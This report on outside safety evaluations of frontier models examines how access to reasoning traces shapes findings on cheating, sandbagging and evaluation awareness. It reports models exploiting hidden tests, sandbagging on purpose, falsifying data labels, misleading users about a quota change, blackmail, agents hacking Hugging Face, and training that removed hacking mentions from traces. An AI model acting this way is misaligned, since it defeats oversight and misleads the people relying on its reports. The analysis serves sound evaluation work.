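Thirty of the 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came from staged scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. In the last of these, an executive who is about to delete the AI is trapped and in danger, and the AI can cancel the emergency call. The model did nothing harmful in any of the 30 runs. METR got the same result earlier with GPT-5, but without access to its reasoning in those scenarios.

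METR could see from the newer model's traces that, in at least one run, the model considered whether letting the executive die would serve its instructions, then decided against it. A model that never thinks of the harmful option would also score zero, but one that weighs it and declines might choose differently under slightly different instructions.

A monitor based on GPT-5 searched the other 51 transcripts for sandbagging and flagged seven, all of which METR judged to be false alarms. METR had previously found that a GPT-5 monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR called its sample very limited and sensibly drew no confident conclusion from it. By the same calculation as for GPT-5, 81 clean transcripts would be consistent with sandbagging in up to about 3.6% of runs, even with perfect detection.

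At this stage, METR found too little cheating to affect its conclusions. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR confirmed 14 as cheating. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

Seven months later, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but considered none of them robust because the model had cheated so often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same standard scaffold. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

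| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, fails at two and cheats on six. If METR counts the cheats as failures, the model succeeds on 20% of the tasks, so its horizon must be shorter than the tasks. If METR counts them as successes, the model succeeds on 80%, so its horizon must be longer. If METR excludes the cheats, the model succeeds on two of four tasks, which puts its horizon at about the length of the tasks but leaves very little data.

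The lack of data explains the huge interval in the middle row. A simple version of METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a strong model, the estimates of h and b depend most on the longest tasks. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of those tasks, so many different curves fit the remaining data.

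None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding a flaw in METR's test, which is a real skill but a different one. Discarding it assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, but models may well cheat more when they are stuck. METR had suggested task difficulty as one possible reason why o3 cheated over 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. If models do cheat more when they are stuck, 71 hours is probably too high.

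The choice of method matters for safety. In November 2025, METR projected a worst case of about 13.4 hours by April 2026 and considered anything below 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below both figures by METR's standard method but far exceeds them by the other two. The comparison is rough because METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of its task suite.

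Raw traces could help METR decide whether an attempt was cheating, but they couldn't show how the model would have performed without the loophole. METR would have to fix the tasks and rerun them to find that out. In the meantime, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had better access to reasoning than it did for o3, but it relied more heavily on OpenAI's own numbers.

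### Is visible misbehaviour reassuring?

METR also learned, from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited three practices: OpenAI did not train against the chain of thought, it monitored its internal use of the model extensively, and it told METR what it found. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

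The argument goes back to METR's 2025 post on o3. METR was glad that o3's cheating was so obvious, and warned developers against the tempting fix of penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, since that can teach the model to hide it.

The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI detects and reports some misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that it would detect misbehaviour by a careful model. A company that could detect only clumsy misbehaviour would also have found plenty of it in this model. In one reported incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI caught that attempt, but it is hard to know how many similar ones succeeded.

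The Hugging Face attack tested the argument within weeks. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on an unreleased OpenAI model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activity leading up to the breach began in May, before METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. The agents often discussed in their raw reasoning what they were doing, which allowed METR's investigators to reconstruct much of their activity.

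Reasoning traces help catch misbehaviour only if somebody reads them in time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests that they weren't protecting these test runs. OpenAI has since increased its chain-of-thought monitoring. METR's argument therefore holds up fairly well on whether current models leave evidence in their reasoning, but badly on whether OpenAI would notice that evidence promptly.

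Because METR worries about models that visibly misbehave less, a developer seems unable to prove that it has really fixed the problem just by showing better behaviour. It would also have to show how it achieved the improvement. In 2025 METR recommended that developers use a monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring software, without punishing the model. A fall in cheating after such repairs would be good news, but not if the developer had trained the model against the monitor. An outsider can't tell which happened from traces of the finished model. METR said that checking this takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, and it has since called for investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

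### What METR agreed to in return

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve both reports. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which OpenAI published on the same day as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, describes the company's general approach. Outside organisations may run their own tests, review OpenAI's methods, or supply experts who try the model on realistic work in their field. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several of the testing organisations direct access to the model's chain of thought, because some sandbagging or scheming might be detectable only there.

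OpenAI offers to pay all of these testers, and no payment depends on the results. METR declines payment for its evaluations, according to its *Evaluation reports*, but accepts free use of the models. METR estimated that it spent about $400,000 in API credits on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers. A tester may publish research if it is not commercial, does not disclose confidential information, and has been "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing". Confidential information includes the outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models, any work the tester produced with them, and the terms of the contract. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may differ.

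METR and OpenAI describe the purpose of the review differently. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which could include judging those conclusions, since people can disagree about whether a statement about risk is accurate. The contract excerpt requires approval and does not limit the grounds for refusing it.

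These terms restrict findings from raw traces the most. Once OpenAI releases a model, METR can freely publish findings that required only public access, including time-horizon scores that anyone could reproduce. But the raw traces of OpenAI's hosted models never become public, so OpenAI still has a say over evidence drawn from them after release.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had redacted parts of its GPT-5 report: some longer extracts from reasoning traces, details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of this affected the report's conclusions or tone. But the redactions left readers with less of GPT-5's reasoning, and less of what OpenAI had promised about it, to check METR's verdict against.

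OpenAI has also restricted how METR processes traces. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that monitors caught more of GPT-5's hidden side tasks when they could read its traces. In that study, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor transcripts from the visible-reasoning endpoint, at OpenAI's request. OpenAI probably asked for this because sending the traces to Claude or Gemini would give a competitor access to them. But a monitor from the same developer may share the tested model's blind spots, and METR could not use another company's model to check for this. METR had previously used an Anthropic model to search o3's outputs for cheating.

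For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI shared far more but kept broad control over publication. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't public. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from raw traces, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. These paraphrases are more independent than a developer's reasoning summary because METR wrote them, but they lose the exact wording that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found informative in o3's traces.

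METR defended the terms of its model evaluations in nearly identical footnotes to the reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that it valued developers sharing technical details in confidence, and that it was reasonable for them to make sure a report didn't accidentally leak those details. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of OpenAI's review. It also wanted to develop outside testing without first setting up a formal oversight relationship.

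METR said in the same footnotes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on.

METR's statement about tone did not apply to the Hugging Face report, which METR said it had edited for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators again had influenced some of its judgement calls. It stood by its substantive conclusions and said OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions that were important to those conclusions.

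This shows how a developer can influence a report without blocking it, though METR deserves credit for the disclosure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was also posted to the online forum LessWrong, where one commenter blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

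The approval right has probably mattered little for the reports on new models so far, because METR concluded each time that the risk was low and OpenAI had no obvious reason to object. It would matter much more if METR found something alarming in an unreleased model's traces and wanted to warn the public. A warning at the end of testing might still come late. METR said of GPT-5 that the best time to act on any serious risks would already have passed when it received access, because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company before its release.

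### DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers

In its list of evaluation reports up to November 2025, METR labels ten of the 13 entries "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. METR used copies of DeepSeek's models hosted by a third party and said it had no affiliation with DeepSeek.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found V3's dangerous autonomous abilities comparable to those of the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that the reasoning model R1 did only marginally better than V3 and roughly matched the leading models of September 2024. METR tested more DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 and again found DeepSeek's latest models about as capable as the leading ones from late 2024.

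METR didn't need DeepSeek's approval to publish any of this. Because R1's weights are open, METR could also have read and quoted the model's full reasoning without a special endpoint, a retention policy or a limit on extracts. Other researchers could run the same model to check METR's claims.

But METR had nobody at DeepSeek to answer its checklist, so it could not ask whether training had pushed R1's reasoning toward looking harmless, whether the company had suppressed some of the model's abilities, or whether its engineers knew how to get much better results. These gaps were tolerable for models that trailed the leading ones by several months, because METR already had experience with similarly capable systems. They would be harder to accept for an open-weight model at the frontier, where METR would have every trace but no inside information about how the model had learned to write them.

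## Apollo Research's tests of four developers' models, 2025 to 2026

METR could read DeepSeek's reasoning without anyone's permission, but evaluators of a closed model can read only what its developer chooses to show them. Apollo Research has tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mainly for deception and sabotage. Because it looked for similar things each time, its tests give some idea of how access varies between developers.

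Public information about these tests is limited. Apollo Research publishes a list of its tests with a few sentences on each. GPT-6 Astra is the only model for which the list states how long Apollo had for testing or on how many days it could see the reasoning. Developers' accounts provide some of the missing details, chiefly Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the table, "not stated" means that the detail is missing from Apollo's list and, for Muse Spark, also from Meta's account of Apollo's tests.

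| Model | Date in Apollo's list | Days of testing | Reasoning Apollo saw | Main finding | Apollo's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Evidence of sandbagging and of strong evaluation awareness | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | Not stated; checkpoints arrived on 24 and 26 January | Some reasoning; form not stated | No egregious misalignment in preliminary tests; high verbalised evaluation awareness | Declined to give a formal assessment |
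| Muse Spark (Meta) | 26 May 2026; Meta dates its report 28 April | Not stated | Some reasoning; form not stated | Highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed | Results on propensity hard to interpret |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Three | Visible chain of thought on two of the days | False data labels in 0.17% of runs; verbalised evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of samples | Low misbehaviour is not substantial evidence either way |
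| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October 2026 | Not stated | Some reasoning; form not stated | Much less misbehaviour than earlier models; more verbalised evaluation awareness | Reduced by the rise in awareness |

Apollo must have read some reasoning from Opus 4.6, Muse Spark and Argon, because it reported what the models wrote there. That text could have been raw or summarised, since a summary can also mention a test. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution describe Apollo's Bronson Schoen as reading unsummarised traces from "frontier labs". The plural suggests raw access to models from labs other than OpenAI, but the notes don't name those labs.

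### Why Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, according to the model's system card. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

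If a model writes that it is in a test and then behaves well, it may be doing so only because it is being tested, and more runs of the same tests would not have settled whether it was. Misbehaviour is easier to interpret. Apollo could report that Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, despite the model's strong evaluation awareness, because a model usually has to suspect a test before it sandbags.

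To separate the two explanations, a tester has to change what the model believes. In the earlier study of o3, the researchers did this by deleting mentions of testing from the model's reasoning. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead suppressed one of the patterns of internal activity that it associates with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. With that pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did normally, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Awareness of being tested had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better than it was. An outside tester would need access to the model's internals, not just its reasoning traces, to run the same experiment.

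The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4.6 and got a very different figure for how often the model said it was being tested. According to O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness*, the institute found that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

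Apollo's "high" and the institute's 2.3% can both be right, because some tests look more contrived than others. But anyone who saw only one of these results would misjudge how often Opus 4.6 says it is being tested. The institute's figures also show that a falling rate of verbalised awareness is not necessarily a good sign. Anthropic reported an improvement on its own measure of verbalised awareness between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but Apollo can't check this independently because its list has no entry for Opus 4.5.

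### Is Muse Spark really the most test-aware model?

Apollo's statement about Muse Spark is based on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Meta, the model frequently called scenarios "alignment tests" and named organisations such as Apollo. It also reasoned explicitly that it should take the aligned action because it was in a safety evaluation. This last behaviour matters most because a model can notice a test without changing what it does.

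Neither Apollo's list nor Meta's account of the tests gives the rate. Meta published rates from its own tests of this model, and they vary widely.

| Where Meta looked | Measure | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, a public test of honesty | Reasoning suspects an alignment test | 36% |
| Public alignment benchmarks, on average | Same | 17.6% |
| Meta's unpublished alignment tests, on average | Same | 1.0% |
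| Tests of chemical and biological knowledge and refusals | Reasoning suspects a test | 0% to 2.1% |
| Sample of safety tests, with the model asked directly | Model says it is a test | About 43% |

Meta suggests two reasons for the gap between public and unpublished tests. Muse Spark's training data may have included discussions of the public ones, or Meta's own scenarios may have seemed more realistic. The first possibility also means that Muse Spark's place in Apollo's ranking may partly reflect when Meta trained it. Apollo adapted some of the tests it gave Muse Spark from its published work with OpenAI on scheming, and the training data for a 2026 model could have included far more about that work than the data for a 2025 model.

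The result also depends on how testers measure awareness. When Meta asked models directly whether a task was a safety test, which requires no reasoning trace, Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 both answered yes about 43% of the time, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 90%. This measure is also flawed, because Meta drew the tasks only from real tests, so a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

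Apollo's ranking is a fair comparison only if Apollo gave the models similar tests and read their reasoning in the same form. If it read full traces from Muse Spark but only summaries from some of the others, it had more chances to see Muse Spark mention a test. Meta itself wrote that it could not compare its awareness results with competitors' because it lacked access to their models' full reasoning. Apollo's statement is therefore good evidence that Muse Spark suspected Apollo's tests unusually often, but much weaker evidence that it recognises tests better than other companies' models do.

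Muse Spark's awareness of being tested may have distorted Apollo's other findings about the model. In tests that gave it a goal without urging it to pursue that goal at all costs, it took covert actions in 8% of cases on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible programming tasks, where Muse Spark falsely claimed to have finished, and 15% in a scenario where another AI agent asked it to lie. Apollo warned that the model often attributed its own honesty to having recognised the test, which made it hard to distinguish "genuine alignment" from "strategic evaluation gaming". The 8% average is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use, at least in situations that resemble the tests.

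Apollo was less sure about sandbagging. It found a statistically significant underperformance rate of 32% in tests that stated explicitly how the model's score would affect its deployment, even though the tests gave the model no goal to protect. Apollo said its results could neither confirm nor rule out that evaluation awareness had influenced the underperformance.

Meta checked whether awareness of being tested affected Muse Spark's behavior in its own evaluations by comparing runs in which the model flagged a possible test with runs in which it didn't. Meta found a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations, though in some of the others the model never flagged a possible test. The difference was clearest on AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Muse Spark correctly declined 86% of the time when it flagged a possible test and 56% of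 the time when it didn't. Meta concluded that awareness had limited impact overall, but called the analysis preliminary. The questions that look most like tests may also be the ones where the right response is most obvious, which would produce the same gap even if awareness didn't change the model's behavior.

### GPT-6 Astra: rare misbehaviour and frequent suspicion

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments over three days. OpenAI gave Apollo high-throughput access, which let it run a large number of samples, and made the chain of thought visible on two of those days. One test simulated a research task on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be harmed. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

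The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 runs for Sol. The number of runs mattered more for Astra. At a rate of 0.17%, a sample of 100 runs would have contained no false labels about 84% of the time, so Apollo could easily have reported that the behaviour had disappeared.

Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. Astra produced no false labels in these runs, whereas the original rate would have produced about 34. The original false labels were therefore probably not random slips, although a warning about accuracy might also make a careless model more careful. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld corrections.

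Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but the model often expressed awareness of being evaluated in its reasoning traces. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the xhigh reasoning setting and 50.6% at max, the highest setting. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

Suppose Astra voiced suspicion in half of its labelling runs and falsified no labels in those runs. If it had falsified labels as often as Sol in the other half, its overall rate would have been about 18%, roughly a hundred times the rate Apollo observed. So verbalised awareness alone can't account for most of the improvement, unless it was far more common in this task than in Apollo's samples generally. OpenAI's account doesn't include a separate awareness rate for the task.

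Apollo's caution still seems right, because Astra may also have recognised tests without writing it down. This is more plausible than it was for earlier models, because OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra can do more without written reasoning than its predecessors, has more control over what it writes, and is less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. A model can also improve greatly on one labelling task without becoming more honest in general, and three days is not long to find out whether Astra's honesty improved or only its labelling.

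Apollo also couldn't tell whether awareness had risen since Sol, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. It instead compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5, which expressed awareness in 27.7% of samples at the xhigh setting. But OpenAI had given METR raw traces from Sol that summer, so access can evidently differ between evaluators of the same model as well as between developers.

OpenAI could read both models' traces, so it could make the comparison that Apollo couldn't. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Sol's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 2.8% of them and Astra's in 9.6%. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. On tasks where neither model voiced awareness, the fall was about 57%. This is decent evidence that the improvement didn't depend on Astra voicing awareness, but it comes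 from the developer, and nobody without Sol's traces can repeat the analysis.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, takes a harsher view than Apollo. It treats several outside results, including the 0.17%, as strong evidence of misalignment. The 17 cases show that Astra will sometimes falsify research data and stand by it, but they can't support a general conclusion about the model.

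The post's better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The whole setup was simulated, and the institute saw in Astra's chain of thought that the model often considered that possibility. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the test would make its behaviour look worse than it is in the real world, whereas awareness of being tested could have made it look better in Apollo's tests.

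### Gemini 4 Argon and traces written for a reader

Apollo found that Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but it also voiced evaluation awareness significantly more, which again reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When Apollo asked Argon whether it was in an evaluation, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning trace and considered how to be honest both there and in its answer.

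The case for reading traces depends mostly on the model writing them for its own use. Someone working out a budget on scrap paper has no reason to make the paper look good. If they know an auditor will collect it, they may still do the sums there, but any explanation of why they moved money is now addressed to the auditor. Argon sometimes wrote its trace for a reader too, and when it did, its descriptions of its motives deserve about as much trust as its final answer.

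The steps a model writes to solve a problem keep more of their value as evidence. METR's tests with difficult clues suggested that a model has to write down steps it can't do in its head, no matter who may read them. A plan to cheat also remains strong evidence that the model considered cheating, though Schoen's earlier observation about o3 complicates this, because a model may choose the bad option if it thinks the testers want to see it. A statement such as "I should be honest here" loses the most value, because a model might write it either out of honesty or because it expects someone to read it.

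Argon's greeting could be innocent. Apollo had asked it about evaluations, and a model that tries to be honest with everyone would naturally include people who read its reasoning. Apollo can't tell from the trace whether this explanation is right. To find out, Apollo would have to see how Argon behaves when it believes nobody is reading, and it might be hard to convince Argon of that, since it greeted its readers unprompted.

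Training can also remove unwelcome thoughts from a trace. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run in which the model's thoughts were exposed to the training process that rewarded it. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

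Google said the small run was not part of any production model, so it doesn't explain Argon's greeting. But a trace from the end of that run would have looked cleaner than one from the beginning, even though the model was cheating more by then.

Apollo had another reason for caution about Argon, unrelated to reasoning traces. The model scored near the maximum on Apollo's tests of how well an AI can sabotage research, and it beat the human baselines. The tests can't measure ability beyond their maximum score.

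### Which comparisons hold up

The safest comparisons are between models from one developer on the same test. Apollo gave Astra and Sol the same labelling task and established without traces that Astra falsified far fewer labels. It also compared the verbalised awareness of Astra and GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Readers can't compare rates across developers, because only Astra's row contains any.

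Giving everyone raw traces would not fix this, because the tests differed in other ways. Apollo examined early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 but a near-final version of Astra, and developers often keep training a model after an early checkpoint. It used 26 evaluations for GPT-5 in August 2025 and six environments for Astra a year later. The reasoning setting also affects the results. Moving Astra from xhigh to max raised its awareness rate by almost ten percentage points, which is most of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5.

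In 2026, Apollo withheld or qualified its judgement on at least one model from each of the four developers, so the difficulty of reaching a firm conclusion isn't limited to one company's training. But in July it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, and its list attaches no warning about evaluation awareness to that finding. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so the missing warning doesn't mean that Sol never suspected it was being tested.

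## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, for example when it would gain something by lying. Each company could read everything its own models wrote, but had to study the other's models as an external evaluator.

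According to VentureBeat, Anthropic justified such exchanges by saying that designing a test scenario involves more choices than any single research team can explore. A rival's tests may therefore find problems that a developer's own tests miss.

### What each company could read

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Of OpenAI's four models, only o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models with a separate trace.

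Both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to OpenAI's report (2025). These safeguards sit outside the model, like a filter that blocks a dangerous request before the model sees it. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes the arrangement as special API access with relaxed filters. An evaluator that is also a competitor can lose its access for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic later revoked API access it had given OpenAI, in a dispute that both companies called unrelated to the tests.

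OpenAI ran all its Claude tests over a public API, usually with reasoning switched on. In a passage quoted by the forum post *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic said that it summarised the Claude 4 models' thought processes only when they were long, about 5% of the time, and showed the rest in full. OpenAI could therefore probably read most of Claude's reasoning word for word, though perhaps less of it in long, complicated scenarios, which are the most likely to produce long traces.

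Anthropic could probably read much less. OpenAI's public API offered summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning but no raw traces, and OpenAI's report mentions no exception for Anthropic. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, mentions none either, although it lists other ways OpenAI's API restricted the tests. For example, outside users couldn't write the opening words of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling that some of Anthropic's tests rely on.

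| | OpenAI testing Claude | Anthropic testing OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Reasoning the tester could read | Probably most traces in full, with long ones summarised | No raw traces through the public API; summaries at most |
| How the tests favoured or penalised one side | OpenAI developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models | Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known tendencies and relied heavily on Claude to score results |
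| Other stated limits | OpenAI knew its own models far better | Most tests used a text-based set-up that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models |

OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because differences in access and familiarity made a fair comparison difficult. Anthropic warned that its scenarios were artificial and unlikely to resemble real use closely.

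The direction of these biases is hard to work out. If a company has refined a scenario until its own model misbehaves, the scenario may trigger less misbehavior in a rival's model, which would make the rival look better. A set-up that suits only the company's own models would make the rival look worse, or merely less competent.

### What the reasoning revealed about motives

Many of the results didn't depend on reasoning traces. In Anthropic's misuse tests, for example, harmful content such as instructions for making drugs would appear in the model's answer. In these tests, o3 and the Claude models resisted simulated users who wanted help with misuse far more often than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did. Anthropic also judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it tested.

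OpenAI's scheming tests depended on traces somewhat more. OpenAI developed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times per model, checking whether the model took a misaligned action and whether it lied about it afterwards. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of this behavior, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

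A tester can usually see a misaligned action in a log, but a lie is harder to establish because a false statement could also be a mistake. OpenAI published several excerpts that show how a reasoning trace can help, but called them highly atypical because the scenarios were designed to stress the models.

In one scenario, o3 had to write a program that sorted a million integers in under a millisecond, along with tests of its speed. It wrote in its trace that the requirement was unrealistic and, about the tests, that "we can craft them to pass". It then claimed to have completed the task. Someone who ran the program without reading the trace would have found it too slow, but might have concluded that o3 had only overestimated how fast it was.

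In another case, o3 believed that a high score on a test would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. In its trace, it decided to get about half the questions right and marked particular ones "purposely wrong". A tester who saw only the answers would have seen a mediocre score and could not have told which errors were deliberate.

The Opus 4 example depended most on seeing the model's reasoning. The model had a fixed quota of 100 units of computing power, which was too few for its task. It found a loophole that let it assign more to a subagent (a second AI agent working under it). When someone confronted it about the change, it planned an explanation that would stress the technical details "without directly admitting to config manipulation". Its answer could have passed for an honest account of a confusing quota system, but the reasoning shows that Opus 4 meant to mislead.

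Anthropic's blackmail tests had no comparable evidence from raw traces. o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. o4-mini's lower rate could mean that it considered blackmail and rejected it, suspected a test, or didn't notice the opportunity. The rates don't show which explanation is correct, and the explanations have very different implications for how o4-mini would behave elsewhere.

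### Was Opus 4 harder to read, or harder to see?

OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's. o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words associated with deception even as it deceived. OpenAI presents this as a difference between the models, but it could read o3's raw text on its own servers, while an unknown share of the Opus 4 text had passed through Anthropic's summariser. The summariser could have replaced blunt phrases with milder ones.

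If Anthropic's 5% figure held in these tests, summaries can't explain much of the pattern. Training may be a better explanation. According to the forum post that quotes the figure, Anthropic applied some optimisation pressure to the reasoning of models before the Claude 4.5 series. Evaluators reading the raw text would still not see anything that this pressure had kept the model from writing.

So an evaluator may miss a model's motive because the model never wrote it down, or because the model wrote it in text the evaluator isn't allowed to read. Unequal access affects only the second case, but an evaluator who finds no motive can't easily tell which case applies.

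### How much can a summary hide?

A simple model shows how large the resulting distortion could be:

**observed rate = true rate × share written × share visible**

The true rate is the share of runs in which the model has a particular motive, such as an intention to mislead the user. The share written is the fraction of those runs in which the motive appears in the raw trace. The share visible is the fraction of those written motives that also appear in what the evaluator reads.

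The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model intends to mislead in 40% of runs and states that intent in its raw trace in 90% of those, so the intent appears in 36% of all raw traces. A summary preserves the stated intent in 40% of those cases, and the final output reveals it in only 5%.

| What the evaluator reads | Calculation | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | 40% × 90% × 100% | 36% |
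| Reasoning summaries | 40% × 90% × 40% | 14.4% |
| Outputs alone | 40% × 90% × 5% | 1.8% |

All three evaluators tested the same model, but if they published their results as though they had tested three different models, the last would look twenty times safer than the first.

Comparing raw traces with summaries can even reverse a ranking. For example, developer A might share raw traces from a model with a true rate of 20%, while developer B shares only summaries from the model in the table. If both models write down the motive in the same share of the cases where they have it, an evaluator would observe 18% for A and 14.4% for B, although B's model has the motive twice as often. A's true rate would have to fall below 16% before its model looked better than B's.

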